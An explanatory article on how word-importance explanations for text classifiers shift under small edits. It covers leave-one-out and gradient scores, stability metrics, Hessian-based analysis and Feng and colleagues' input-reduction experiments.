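# Second-Order Sensitivity of Word-Importance Explanations

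## How word-importance explanations are made and compared

A word-importance explanation gives each word in a text a score for how much that word affected a model's prediction. Software usually shows the scores as a heatmap, with stronger highlighting for words that mattered more. Someone who asks why a program flagged a job application or a bank transfer may get the text back with two or three words highlighted, which is useful only if those words influenced the decision.

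A very small edit can greatly change which words an explanation marks as important. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a question-answering model the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" and repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the model kept its answer. "Advertisement" went from the most important word at the second step to the least important at the third, after a single deletion. They named this behaviour second-order sensitivity.

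### Scoring the words

A text classifier assigns a probability to each possible label for a text, such as 0.93 for "negative" and 0.07 for "positive". The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. The model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred). The gradient with respect to a word lists, for each number in its embedding, how fast the confidence would rise or fall if that number changed slightly.

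The most direct way to score a word is to delete it and see what happens. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with sentiment classifiers, and Feng and colleagues define the score, called leave-one-out importance, as the fall in the model's confidence:

$$g(x_i) = f_y(\mathbf{x}) - f_y(\mathbf{x}_{-i})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the text, $x_i$ is its $i$-th word, $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$ is the text without that word, $y$ is the label the model predicted for the full text, and $f_y$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. If removing "slow" lowers the model's confidence in "negative" from 0.93 to 0.63, "slow" scores 0.30.

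Scores can also be negative, which means that the model was more confident without the word. Li and colleagues used a slightly different formula, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the *correct* label, and some of their most informative results were negative scores. For example, deleting "bonehead" from the strongly positive line "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the model's judgement. Their formula finds words that mislead a model, whereas Feng and colleagues track the predicted label, which explains what the model did whether or not it was right.

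Computing leave-one-out importance for a text of $n$ words takes $n+1$ model calls, one for the full text and one for each deleted word. But the method needs no access to the model's internals, which is why Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, chose it for models that companies can use only through an outside provider's interface. They applied the same formula to encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and classify it, and to decoders such as Llama, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A decoder has no built-in list of labels, so they placed each text in a fixed prompt and used the probabilities the model assigned to the label words as its next output.

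Gradient importance gets a similar score far more cheaply. Suppose that deleting a word amounts to setting its embedding $e_i$ to zero. The embedding then moves by $-e_i$, and a straight-line estimate of the effect multiplies each part of that move by the matching slope and adds up the results. The estimated fall in confidence is therefore the dot product of the embedding and its gradient:

$$g(x_i) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f_y(\mathbf{x})$$

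For example, a word with embedding (0.5, −0.2) and gradient (0.4, 0.1) has a score of 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. One forward pass gives the prediction, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the words, however long the text. Feng and colleagues report that this shortcut picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive search, although they used leave-one-out importance to draw the heatmap for the QuickBooks question.

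A straight-line estimate is inaccurate where the model's output curves. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the output. The paper proposes integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over some 20 to 300 points on a straight line from a baseline (for text, embeddings of all zeros) to the real input. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on the baseline, so $x$ gets a score of 1 in the example.

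*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the text with random words removed and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more. The weights in that formula, usually limited to a handful of words, are the explanation.

Papers compute "gradient" explanations differently, and the differences affect how words are ranked. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) scores inputs by their squared derivatives. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022), Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues sum the absolute values of the gradient across a word's embedding. Both methods discard the sign, so a word that counted against the predicted label can score as high as one that counted for it.

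### First-order and second-order sensitivity

Feng and colleagues use "first-order sensitivity" to mean how much the model's output changes when the input changes slightly. The name comes from calculus, because an explanation built from gradients is a first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation of the model near one input. Second-order sensitivity is how much the *explanation* changes when the input changes slightly. Since importance scores already measure change in the output, second-order sensitivity for gradient importance depends on the Hessian, the table of the output's second derivatives.

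Deleting a word can barely change a model's confidence but greatly change the importance scores of the remaining words. Suppose that deleting "film" from a review lowers the confidence from 0.93 to 0.92. The leave-one-out importance of "film" is then 0.01, so the model has low first-order sensitivity to its deletion. The same deletion could still cut the importance score of "slow" from 0.30 to 0.05. Feng and colleagues attribute the shifting heatmap to this combination of low first-order and high second-order sensitivity to the deleted word.

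Both "second-order" and "sensitivity" have other meanings in the literature. Other authors call an explanation "second-order" if it contains second derivatives, typically to score pairs of words as well as single words. Such an explanation may or may not be stable under small edits, so it can be second-order in this sense without having high second-order sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a desirable property of explanations, roughly that if changing one input alone changes the prediction, that input must get a nonzero score.

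The property Feng and colleagues described also goes by other names. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if an imperceptible change to an image substantially alters the explanation but not the label. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) uses "attributional robustness" for the opposite quality. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses "explanation sensitivity" and measures it as the largest change in the explanation within a given distance of the input. That last definition suits images better than text, because a pixel's value can change very slightly, while the smallest edit to a sentence changes a whole character or word. Researchers working with text therefore have to decide which edits count as small.

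### Measuring how far an explanation has moved

Measuring how much an explanation changed requires a distance between two lists of scores. The comparison is clearest when the edit is prediction-preserving, meaning that the model still predicts the same label afterward. If the label changes, the two explanations are for different predictions, so we would expect them to differ.

In an invented example, a classifier labels the six-word review "a clever but painfully slow film" negative. One edit changes "film" to "movie", and a separate edit to the original changes "but" to "yet". The label stays negative after either edit. The table gives each word's leave-one-out importance, with its rank in brackets.

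| Word | Original | "film" → "movie" | "but" → "yet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 (5) | 0.02 (5) | 0.08 (3) |
| clever | −0.08 (6) | −0.07 (6) | 0.05 (4) |
| but / yet | 0.10 (3) | 0.09 (3) | 0.01 (6) |
| painfully | 0.24 (2) | 0.28 (1) | 0.03 (5) |
| slow | 0.30 (1) | 0.26 (2) | 0.31 (1) |
| film / movie | 0.05 (4) | 0.06 (4) | 0.12 (2) |

*Rank correlation* compares the whole ordering. Spearman's version takes the difference $d$ between each word's two ranks and computes

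$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. After the "movie" edit two words have swapped neighbouring places, the squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$. After the "yet" edit they add up to 30 and $\rho$ drops to 0.14. Kendall's version counts pairs of words instead. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses a simple relative of it, the share of pairs that keep their order, which here is 14 of 15 after the first edit and 9 of 15 after the second.

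*Top-k overlap* compares only the words in the first $k$ places. With $k = 3$, the original top words are "slow", "painfully" and "but". All three stay in the top three after the "movie" edit, so the overlap is 1. Only "slow" stays after the "yet" edit, so the overlap is one third.

*Flip rate* is the share of inputs for which the top-ranked word changes. The "movie" edit is a flip because "painfully" replaces "slow" as the top-ranked word. The "yet" edit is not a flip, so the flip rate over the two cases is 0.5.

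So the measures disagree about which edit changed the explanation more. Flip rate counts the "movie" edit as unstable, though it barely changed the explanation, and misses the "yet" edit, which reordered nearly everything below first place. I would not call either result wrong. If an interface highlights a single word, flip rate measures exactly what its users see. Someone who reads the whole heatmap would notice the "yet" edit and perhaps not the "movie" edit.

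Papers also apply the same measure in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. The "Top-5 Overlap" of Zhang and colleagues is a Jaccard similarity, the number of words the two sets share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If three of the top five words stay in the top five after an edit, the share retained is 0.6, but the Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares the top half of the words by absolute score and sets negative rank correlations to zero. Ranking by absolute score would move "clever" from sixth place to fourth in the original review. The correlation after the "yet" edit would then fall from 0.14 to −0.03, which would be set to 0.

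Explanations of text are also hard to compare because an edit can change which words there are. The table matches "film" with "movie" by position. That works for a swap but not for a deletion, which moves every later word one place to the left. Zhang and colleagues define the top word by its position and describe no step for realigning the text after words are deleted or reordered. Taken literally, their formula would count a flip whenever a word before the top word was deleted, even if the same word stayed on top. Matching by spelling instead fails for swaps, because it treats a synonym as a new word. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, propose giving partial credit for synonyms.

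In the same paper, Burger and colleagues changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of heartburn, and compared the LIME explanations before and after. The similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. "Heartburn" was the top word both times, so flip rate would have recorded no change. The 0.10 came from a measure they call Kendall's, but their formula counts the places at which the two lists differ, not the pairs of words that change order. This is much harsher, because one word moving up the list can put several others out of place.

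Burger and colleagues also searched for edits that would push the similarity below 50% on short texts averaging 11 words. The search succeeded every time by their Kendall measure, 88% of the time by Jaccard similarity, and only 7% of the time by a version of rank-biased overlap, which compares the lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top. They attribute the 100% rate mostly to LIME's random sampling, which shifts the lower-ranked words even when nobody edits the text.

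Comparing raw scores instead of ranks can miss a change in the top word. The "movie" edit changed the top word, yet the straight-line distance between the scores before and after it is just 0.06. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with tabular data in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They reran SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, on the same model and input. Runs with numerically close scores could still have different leading features.

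Each measure is easier to interpret alongside its expected value for two unrelated explanations. For two random orderings of six words, the rank correlation averages 0, the top-3 overlap averages 0.5, and the top word differs five times in six. Chance alone gives an average overlap of 0.5 when $k$ is half the words, so in that case an overlap of 0.5 does not indicate moderate agreement.

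## Why a word can matter little to the prediction and much to the explanation

A word can have an importance score of zero and still determine which of its neighbours is highlighted, because first-order and second-order sensitivity are only loosely related mathematically.

### What an edit does to the gradient

Suppose an edit moves the embedding of word $i$ by a small amount $D$. For simplicity, treat each embedding as a single number. The output then changes by about

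$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, D$$

and the gradient at another word $j$ changes by about

$$H_{ji}\, D, \qquad \text{where } H_{ji} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\, \partial x_i}$$

is the Hessian's entry for the two words. With full embeddings $D$ becomes a list and $H_{ji}$ a square block of the Hessian, but the argument stays the same. The two formulas have only $D$ in common. A more accurate estimate of the output change would add $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}D^2$, and that term doesn't involve $H_{ji}$ either. So the gradient at word $i$ can be close to zero while $H_{ji}$ is large.

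A function of three inputs shows this happening:

$$f = 0.5y + 0.2z + a(z - y)$$

When $y = z = 1$ and $a = 0$, the output is 0.7, and the gradients of $y$ and $z$ are 0.5 and 0.2. Changing $a$ to 0.3 leaves the output at 0.7, because $z - y$ is zero, but swaps the gradients to 0.2 and 0.5. The Hessian entries linking $a$ to $y$ and $z$ are −1 and +1, and multiplying them by 0.3 gives exactly these changes. Because $y$ and $z$ both equal 1, their gradient importance scores (embedding times gradient) equal their gradients, so the top feature changes from $y$ to $z$. The score of $a$ is zero at both values of $a$.

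$a$ shifts the model's reliance from $y$ to $z$. When $y$ and $z$ are equal, the output is the same whichever one the model relies on. If $z$ were 0 instead of 1, the same shift would cut the output from 0.5 to 0.2, and $a$ would have a steep gradient. A zero gradient can therefore mean that a word has no effect, or that it has several effects that cancel. Changing a word whose effects cancel can rearrange the heatmap, but readers can't tell this from the word's score.

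Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) explain this geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. A hiker who follows a contour line around a hill stays at one height, but the uphill direction turns as the contour bends. Similarly, an input can move along its surface without changing the output, and the gradient turns wherever the surface curves. Moving $a$ from 0 to 0.3 follows such a surface exactly, and the gradient turns by 46 degrees but keeps its length.

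For a larger edit, one has to add up the Hessian's effect along the whole path from the old input to the new one. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this to show that limiting the size of the Hessian limits how much a gradient explanation can change.

### The exact version for deleted words

Leave-one-out importance involves no derivatives, and here the matching quantity is exact. Word $j$ scores $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{-j})$ in the full text. Once word $i$ has gone, it scores $f(\mathbf{x}_{-i}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{-i,-j})$. Subtracting the new score from the old one gives the second difference:

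$$\Delta_{ij} = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{-i}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{-j}) + f(\mathbf{x}_{-i,-j})$$

Removing word $i$ lowers word $j$'s score by exactly $\Delta_{ij}$ (or raises it, if $\Delta_{ij}$ is negative). In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) treat this expression as the discrete equivalent of a second derivative and note that it is zero if the two features do not interact.

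In an invented example with a three-word text, ABC, the model's confidence in its original prediction is 0.90 for ABC, 0.90 for BC, 0.60 for AC, 0.85 for AB, 0.88 for C alone and 0.50 for B alone.

| Word | Score in ABC | Second difference with A | Score in BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 | – | – |
| B | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
| C | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |

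Removing A does not change the model's confidence, but it changes the top word from B to C. Nobody could have predicted this from the first heatmap, which depends only on the confidence for the full text and for the three texts with one word missing. The second heatmap also depends on the confidence for B alone and for C alone, which leave-one-out never computes when it explains ABC. A's score of zero guarantees only that BC gets the same confidence as ABC.

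A's own score is just as unstable. It is 0 only when both B and C are present. The second difference is the same whichever of the two words is removed first, so removing B lowers A's score by the same 0.28, to −0.28. Next to C alone, A lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.60. Removing C instead raises A's score to 0.35, because next to B alone, A raises the confidence from 0.50 to 0.85.

Gradient scores lack this symmetry. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, propose a general measure of how much one feature influences another feature's score, averaged over many subsets of the remaining features. One of their test functions is $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. With both inputs at 1, each has a gradient-times-input score of 2. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score of $x_1$ by 1, but setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score of $x_2$ by 2. Under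 the same changes, the leave-one-out scores both fall by 1. So in gradient explanations, editing one word can change a second word's score by a different amount than editing the second word changes the first word's score.

The sign of the second difference is also informative. It is negative for A and C, because removing both lowers the prediction by 0.40, while removing them separately lowers it by only 0 and 0.05. They are substitutes, since B needs either A or C beside it. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four-way comparison to study deleting words from prompts, and predicts that deleting redundant words together will do *less* harm than the separate deletions would suggest. Deleting substitutes together does more. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either may have almost no effect, while deleting both may have a large one. Pairs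 like this are an obvious source of shifting heatmaps. Both words start with low scores, so a procedure that deletes the least important word may well pick one of them, and the other then jumps in importance.

A model can have large second differences without being defective. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that a sentiment model *should* show an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and that a network without one needs fixing. Deleting "not" usually changes the prediction, so the word has a high score and a reader would expect the explanation to change too. Words like A are more of a problem because they have strong interactions but low scores, so a reader would not expect deleting them to change the explanation.

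### Rescaling the scores and reordering them

Scores can change a lot without changing the ranking. If word $j$ outranks word $k$, removing word $i$ makes them swap places only if $\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_{ik}$ is larger than the gap between their scores. In the three-word example, the gap between B and C is 0.25 and the second differences are 0.63 apart, so B and C swap places.

This condition matters for reading the best-known analysis of the problem. Ghorbani and colleagues examined whether fragile explanations come from the nonlinearity of deep networks or also occur in high-dimensional linear models, as adversarial examples (small edits that change the prediction) do. They analyzed the score $S$ that a network gives the predicted class before converting its scores to probabilities. A linear model has $S = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a fixed list of weights. Its gradient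 is $\mathbf{w}$ for every input and its Hessian is zero, so no edit can change the heatmap, and fragile explanations therefore require some nonlinearity.

The simplest nonlinear model they considered is $S = g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$, a weighted sum passed through a curved function $g$. If the input moves by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the importance of each feature changes, as a proportion of its old value, by about

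$$\frac{g''(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})}{g'(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})}\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

If every feature changes by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that training and preprocessing keep the length of $\mathbf{w}$ roughly fixed. With length 1 and equal weights, the sum of the absolute weights is the square root of the number of features, so it is 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000. In an image with many pixels, changes too small to see in each pixel can therefore add up to a large change in importance.

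The formula does not depend on $i$, so every feature's importance changes by the same proportion. This happens because the gradient is always $\mathbf{w}$ multiplied by a single number. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each heatmap by its total before comparing heatmaps, so that a general rise or fall doesn't count as a change. By that standard, this model's heatmap never changes. They also point out that this nudge is the one that changes the prediction most, so in this model the importance scores can't change unless the output does too. Geometrically, the surfaces of constant output are flat. The argument about dimension shows that importance scores can change dramatically in size, but it leaves open whether they change order.

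The argument also applies more to images than to text. An attack on an image changes every pixel slightly, whereas a single-word edit moves one embedding a long way and leaves the others alone. For a word edit, the sum that grows with dimension therefore covers only the few hundred numbers in that embedding, however long the text is.

Leave-one-out scores behave in much the same way. Suppose each word adds a fixed amount to a total, and the confidence is a logistic function of that total. Words that add 2, 1 and 1 give a confidence of 0.982 and scores of 0.101, 0.029 and 0.029. After one of the weaker words is deleted, the remaining two score 0.222 and 0.072. Both scores have more than doubled after the loss of a word that scored only 0.029, so the second differences are not zero. The order of the remaining words cannot change, though, because removing a word that adds more to the total always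 lowers the confidence more. This deletion would therefore count as a large change in the explanation in a study that compares raw scores, but as no change in one that compares ranks.

Reordering needs a gradient that changes direction, and two layers are enough for that. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse

$$S = \sum_k v_k\, g(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \nabla S = \sum_k v_k\, g'(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_k$$

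where each hidden unit $k$ has its own weights $\mathbf{w}_k$. The gradient is now a mixture of the units' weights, and each unit's share of the mixture depends on the input. An edit that raises one unit's share and lowers another's will turn the gradient towards different features. The appendix assumes that the units' weight vectors are all at right angles. The gradient then changes fastest when the input moves along the weights of one particular unit, whereas the score changes fastest along the whole mixture. They conclude that the two directions are not parallel.

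"Not parallel" is a weaker condition than "perpendicular", but the difference is small when there are many units. If all the units contribute equally to the gradient, the angle is 45 degrees for two units and 84 degrees for a hundred.

They also measured the angle between the direction in which the score rises fastest and the direction in which the gradient changes fastest in a trained network, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They describe the two directions as generally orthogonal. An attacker who moves an image in the second direction therefore changes the explanation as quickly as possible while hardly changing the score. In the example with $y$, $z$ and $a$, the angle is exactly 90 degrees because the output is flat along $a$ and no other direction changes the gradient faster.

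Right angles are unsurprising here, though, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always within about three degrees of perpendicular. The measurement shows that the directions are unrelated, which is enough for an attacker who can choose any direction. Deleting a word, however, moves the input in one fixed direction. Feng and colleagues accordingly claim only that, for text, the direction with the smallest gradient can *sometimes* coincide with a very steep change in the explanation. Experiments on words are needed to measure how often this happens.

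### Where the calculus gives out

The derivative formulas assume small steps, but deleting a word is a large one. If deletion means setting a word's embedding to zero, the second difference for words $i$ and $j$ is roughly $e_i^\top H_{ij}\, e_j$, where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are their embeddings and $H_{ij}$ is the Hessian block for the pair. This approximation is a useful guide to which pairs might interact. The second difference itself is exact for steps of any size.

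Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, illustrate how a gradient can miss an effect with the function $\log(1 + e^{u})$, which is nearly flat for very negative $u$ and then rises. At $u = -6$ its slope is 0.0025. Based on that slope, raising $u$ by 8 would increase the function by 0.02, but the actual increase is 2.12. They recommend the Hessian for such cases because, they argue, it stays informative where the gradient vanishes. But the second derivative at $u = -6$ is also 0.0025, and including it improves the estimate only to 0.10. The second-order formula they quote is exact because it takes the Hessian at some unknown point between the old input and the new one. The Hessian at the old input can also miss the effect.

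ReLU units are a more extreme case. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so a network of them consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. Within a piece the gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero, but at a kink the gradient jumps. A calculation with $H$ would therefore indicate perfect stability right up to the point where the heatmap changes. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues had to replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation before they could search for edits that change explanations. The edits they found also changed explanations in the original networks. BERT and Llama use smooth units, so their Hessians do not vanish in this way, although they still describe the network only near one input.

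The second difference works at kinks without adjustment. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, derive it from the mixed second derivative by comparing the slope along one input at two values of the other. It approximates that derivative when the steps are small, and with large steps it tests whether a plane passes through all four points, which happens only if the two inputs contribute separately. For a ReLU applied to $x_1 + x_2$, with each input set to −1 or 1, the four outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the second difference is 2 even though the second derivative is zero everywhere it exists.

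How accurate a gradient or Hessian estimate is for a language model depends on how quickly the higher-order Taylor terms shrink. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate leave-one-out scores from terms beyond the gradient, partly because linear estimates can understate a deletion's effect. They make a deletion gradual by progressively reducing the model's attention to a passage. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with one prompt of twelve short passages, only one of which answered the question, and the terms shrank steadily over the four orders they measured. This is mildly encouraging for stopping at the Hessian. But they computed the answer passage's effect exactly and kept that passage in place throughout, so the result covers only interactions among the eleven irrelevant passages. They also warn that the terms may not shrink as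 steadily if the deletion is made gradual in another way.

### How strong the interactions are in language models

The worked examples show that a word can have no importance and strong interactions, but they do not show that this is common. One result for a large model suggests that interactions are often small. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses paragraphs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It compares the effect on Llama 3.1 70B of removing a whole paragraph with the sum of the leave-one-out scores of the paragraph's sentences. The two would be equal if the sentences did not interact, and their correlation was 0.97.

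This is good evidence that adding up sentence scores identifies the paragraphs that matter, which is what they needed it for. It is weaker evidence about heatmaps. A few influential paragraphs among many irrelevant ones can produce a high correlation, and positive and negative second differences cancel in a sum. In the three-word example, removing A and B together lowers the prediction by 0.28 less than the sum of their separate scores, and removing A and C lowers it by 0.35 more. Those errors nearly cancel when added, but they shift the scores of B and C in opposite directions. Words within a sentence also probably interact more than sentences within a paragraph.

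Studies that look directly for interactions find them. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reconstructed language models' outputs 20% more faithfully with interactions included than with a separate score for each feature. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that most interactions had almost no effect, and that the strongest 3% to 5% were enough to reproduce a model's output closely for every possible combination of masked words. That can still be many interactions, since even ten words have 1,024 possible combinations and 3% of those is about 31.

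Interactions also add up as more words are deleted. Raiyan and colleagues prove that, if no pair's interaction exceeds a fixed limit, the harm from deleting $q$ words is at most a term for their individual scores plus a term proportional to $q(q-1)/2$, the number of pairs among them. Deleting twenty words instead of two raises the number of pairs from 1 to 190. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of each prompt for Llama-3 8B, accuracy on text classification fell from 94.9% to 92.1%, but the share of mathematical reasoning problems solved fell from 78.6% to 14.6%. They attribute the larger drop to interactions among the deleted words. That is plausible, but the importance scores came from a separate BERT model, which may simply have given low scores to words that Llama needed.

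If strong interactions are as sparse as these studies suggest, deleting a single word should usually leave a heatmap roughly unchanged, but in a few cases should rearrange it completely. The average change could then be low even if some individual explanations are very misleading.

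## What happens when the least important words are removed one by one

Feng and colleagues saw the heatmap shift as they deleted the words it marked as unimportant. If the highlighted words drive a prediction, they should remain after the others are deleted and still make some sense to a reader. On three tasks, the models kept their predictions as most of the words were deleted, but often only a fragment such as "did" or "dancing" remained.

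### Input reduction

Input reduction scores every word in a text, deletes the one with the lowest score (so words with negative scores go first) and runs the model on the rest. If the prediction is unchanged, it rescores the remaining words and deletes another. When a deletion changes the prediction, the procedure stops and returns the text as it was before that deletion. The model is exactly as accurate on the reduced texts as on the full ones because it makes the same predictions on both.

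Always deleting the lowest-scoring word may not lead to the shortest possible text. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once and can delete any of the five lowest-scoring words. It has fewer options as the text shrinks. With seven words left, it can delete any of the four lowest-scoring words, and with four or fewer left, it can delete only the lowest.

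They tested three tasks:

- In SQuAD, a model answers a question by marking a span in a paragraph. They shortened the question, and the model (DrQA) had to keep marking exactly the same span.
- In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened the hypothesis for a model called BiMPM.
- In VQA, a model answers a question about an image. They shortened the question for a model called Show, Ask, Attend and Answer.

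The paragraph, the other sentence and the image stayed intact. All three models predate the widespread use of transformers in language processing. They use LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word.

### What remained, and whether people could use it

On average, the beam search left 2.27 words of a SQuAD question, 1.50 of an SNLI hypothesis and 2.30 of a VQA question. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. When the search reduced the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", DrQA's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

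To test whether the fragments still contained enough information, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the full texts and another with the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw the original text and chose which of two shortened versions they preferred, one made by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random until the same number remained.

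| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct answer. The losses are large for both kinds of question and for entailment, where people did worse than the 33% they would get by guessing among three labels. The neutral score hardly changed, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural choice when a hypothesis contains almost no information.

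People also kept much of their accuracy on contradictions, and some of the paper's examples suggest why. One premise describes a man adjusting dials with his mouth open, and the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" shrinks to "sleeping". Another premise mentions a black shirt, and "the man is wearing a blue shirt" shrinks to "blue". In both cases, the remaining word is the one that contradicts the premise. A single remaining word can therefore still be meaningful, so the evidence that models respond to meaningless text is much stronger for the questions than for the contradictions.

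### The Broncos and QuickBooks questions

The clearest example of a model ignoring a necessary word comes from a paragraph about the Super Bowl, which states that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The table shows the question as words are removed. DrQA gives separate confidences for where the answer starts and ends.

| Question | Confidence (start, end) | Next word deleted |
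|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | – |

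Once "Broncos" is deleted, the question no longer identifies the team, and the paragraph contains two possible answers. DrQA still chooses Stanford with almost the same confidence. A heatmap of the full question would have shown this problem, because "Broncos" has the lowest score and would not be highlighted. Feng and colleagues therefore attribute this case to the model, not the explanation. They add that a heatmap of the full text does not show the problem when the model begins to ignore a necessary word only after a few other words are removed.

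The Broncos path shows only the lowest-ranked word at each step. Feng and colleagues show how all the words ranked in a series of heatmaps for the QuickBooks question. In the accompanying paragraph, Death Wish Coffee beats nine other contenders in a contest and has a 30-second commercial aired free of charge. The first word removed is "contest", which still leaves a good question: "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?" At this step "advertisement" is the most important word and "QuickBooks" the least. Deleting "QuickBooks" moves "advertisement" from first place to last, so it is removed next. "Company" and "free" follow, leaving "What won due to", which is later reduced to "What won".

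Removing "QuickBooks" dropped "advertisement" from first place to last, so the second differences must have been large enough to overcome its lead over every other remaining word. "QuickBooks" therefore interacted strongly with those words, even though it had the lowest score.

### Overconfidence and second-order sensitivity

Feng and colleagues offer two explanations for these results, each accounting for different observations. The first is that models are overconfident on meaningless inputs. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right label of a real text, but never for being unsure about a fragment. The fragments resemble the "rubbish examples" of image research, inputs that belong to no class but still get confident predictions. This explanation is supported by the models' high confidence and people's low accuracy on the fragments, as in the Broncos question.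 It also motivates their remedy, fine-tuning the models to be uncertain about reduced texts.

Stopping training sooner would not have solved the problem of overconfidence. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of DrQA saved after every pass through the training data, and early copies gave similar results to later ones. They were testing a common explanation for overconfidence, which is that a model overfits late in training, when it makes its probabilities more extreme without becoming more accurate.

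Overconfidence alone cannot explain the QuickBooks heatmaps. A model that adds up a fixed contribution from each word could easily be overconfident, and its confidence could stay high when only one word is left. But deleting words never changes the order of the remaining words in such a model, so input reduction would remove words from the lowest-ranked up and end with the word that ranked highest at the start. The beam search would reach the same result, because it cannot delete any of the three highest-ranked words until only three are left.

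Comparing the last surviving words with the words highlighted in the full text can reveal reordering without any intermediate heatmap. Feng and colleagues say that the two generally differ, and they ask why leave-one-out picks out sensible words in a full text when input reduction ends with nonsensical ones. Second-order sensitivity explains this, because the ranking can change as words are removed, so that a low-ranked word rises or a high-ranked word falls and is removed next. They don't report how often the surviving and highlighted words differ, although they could have calculated this from their experiment.

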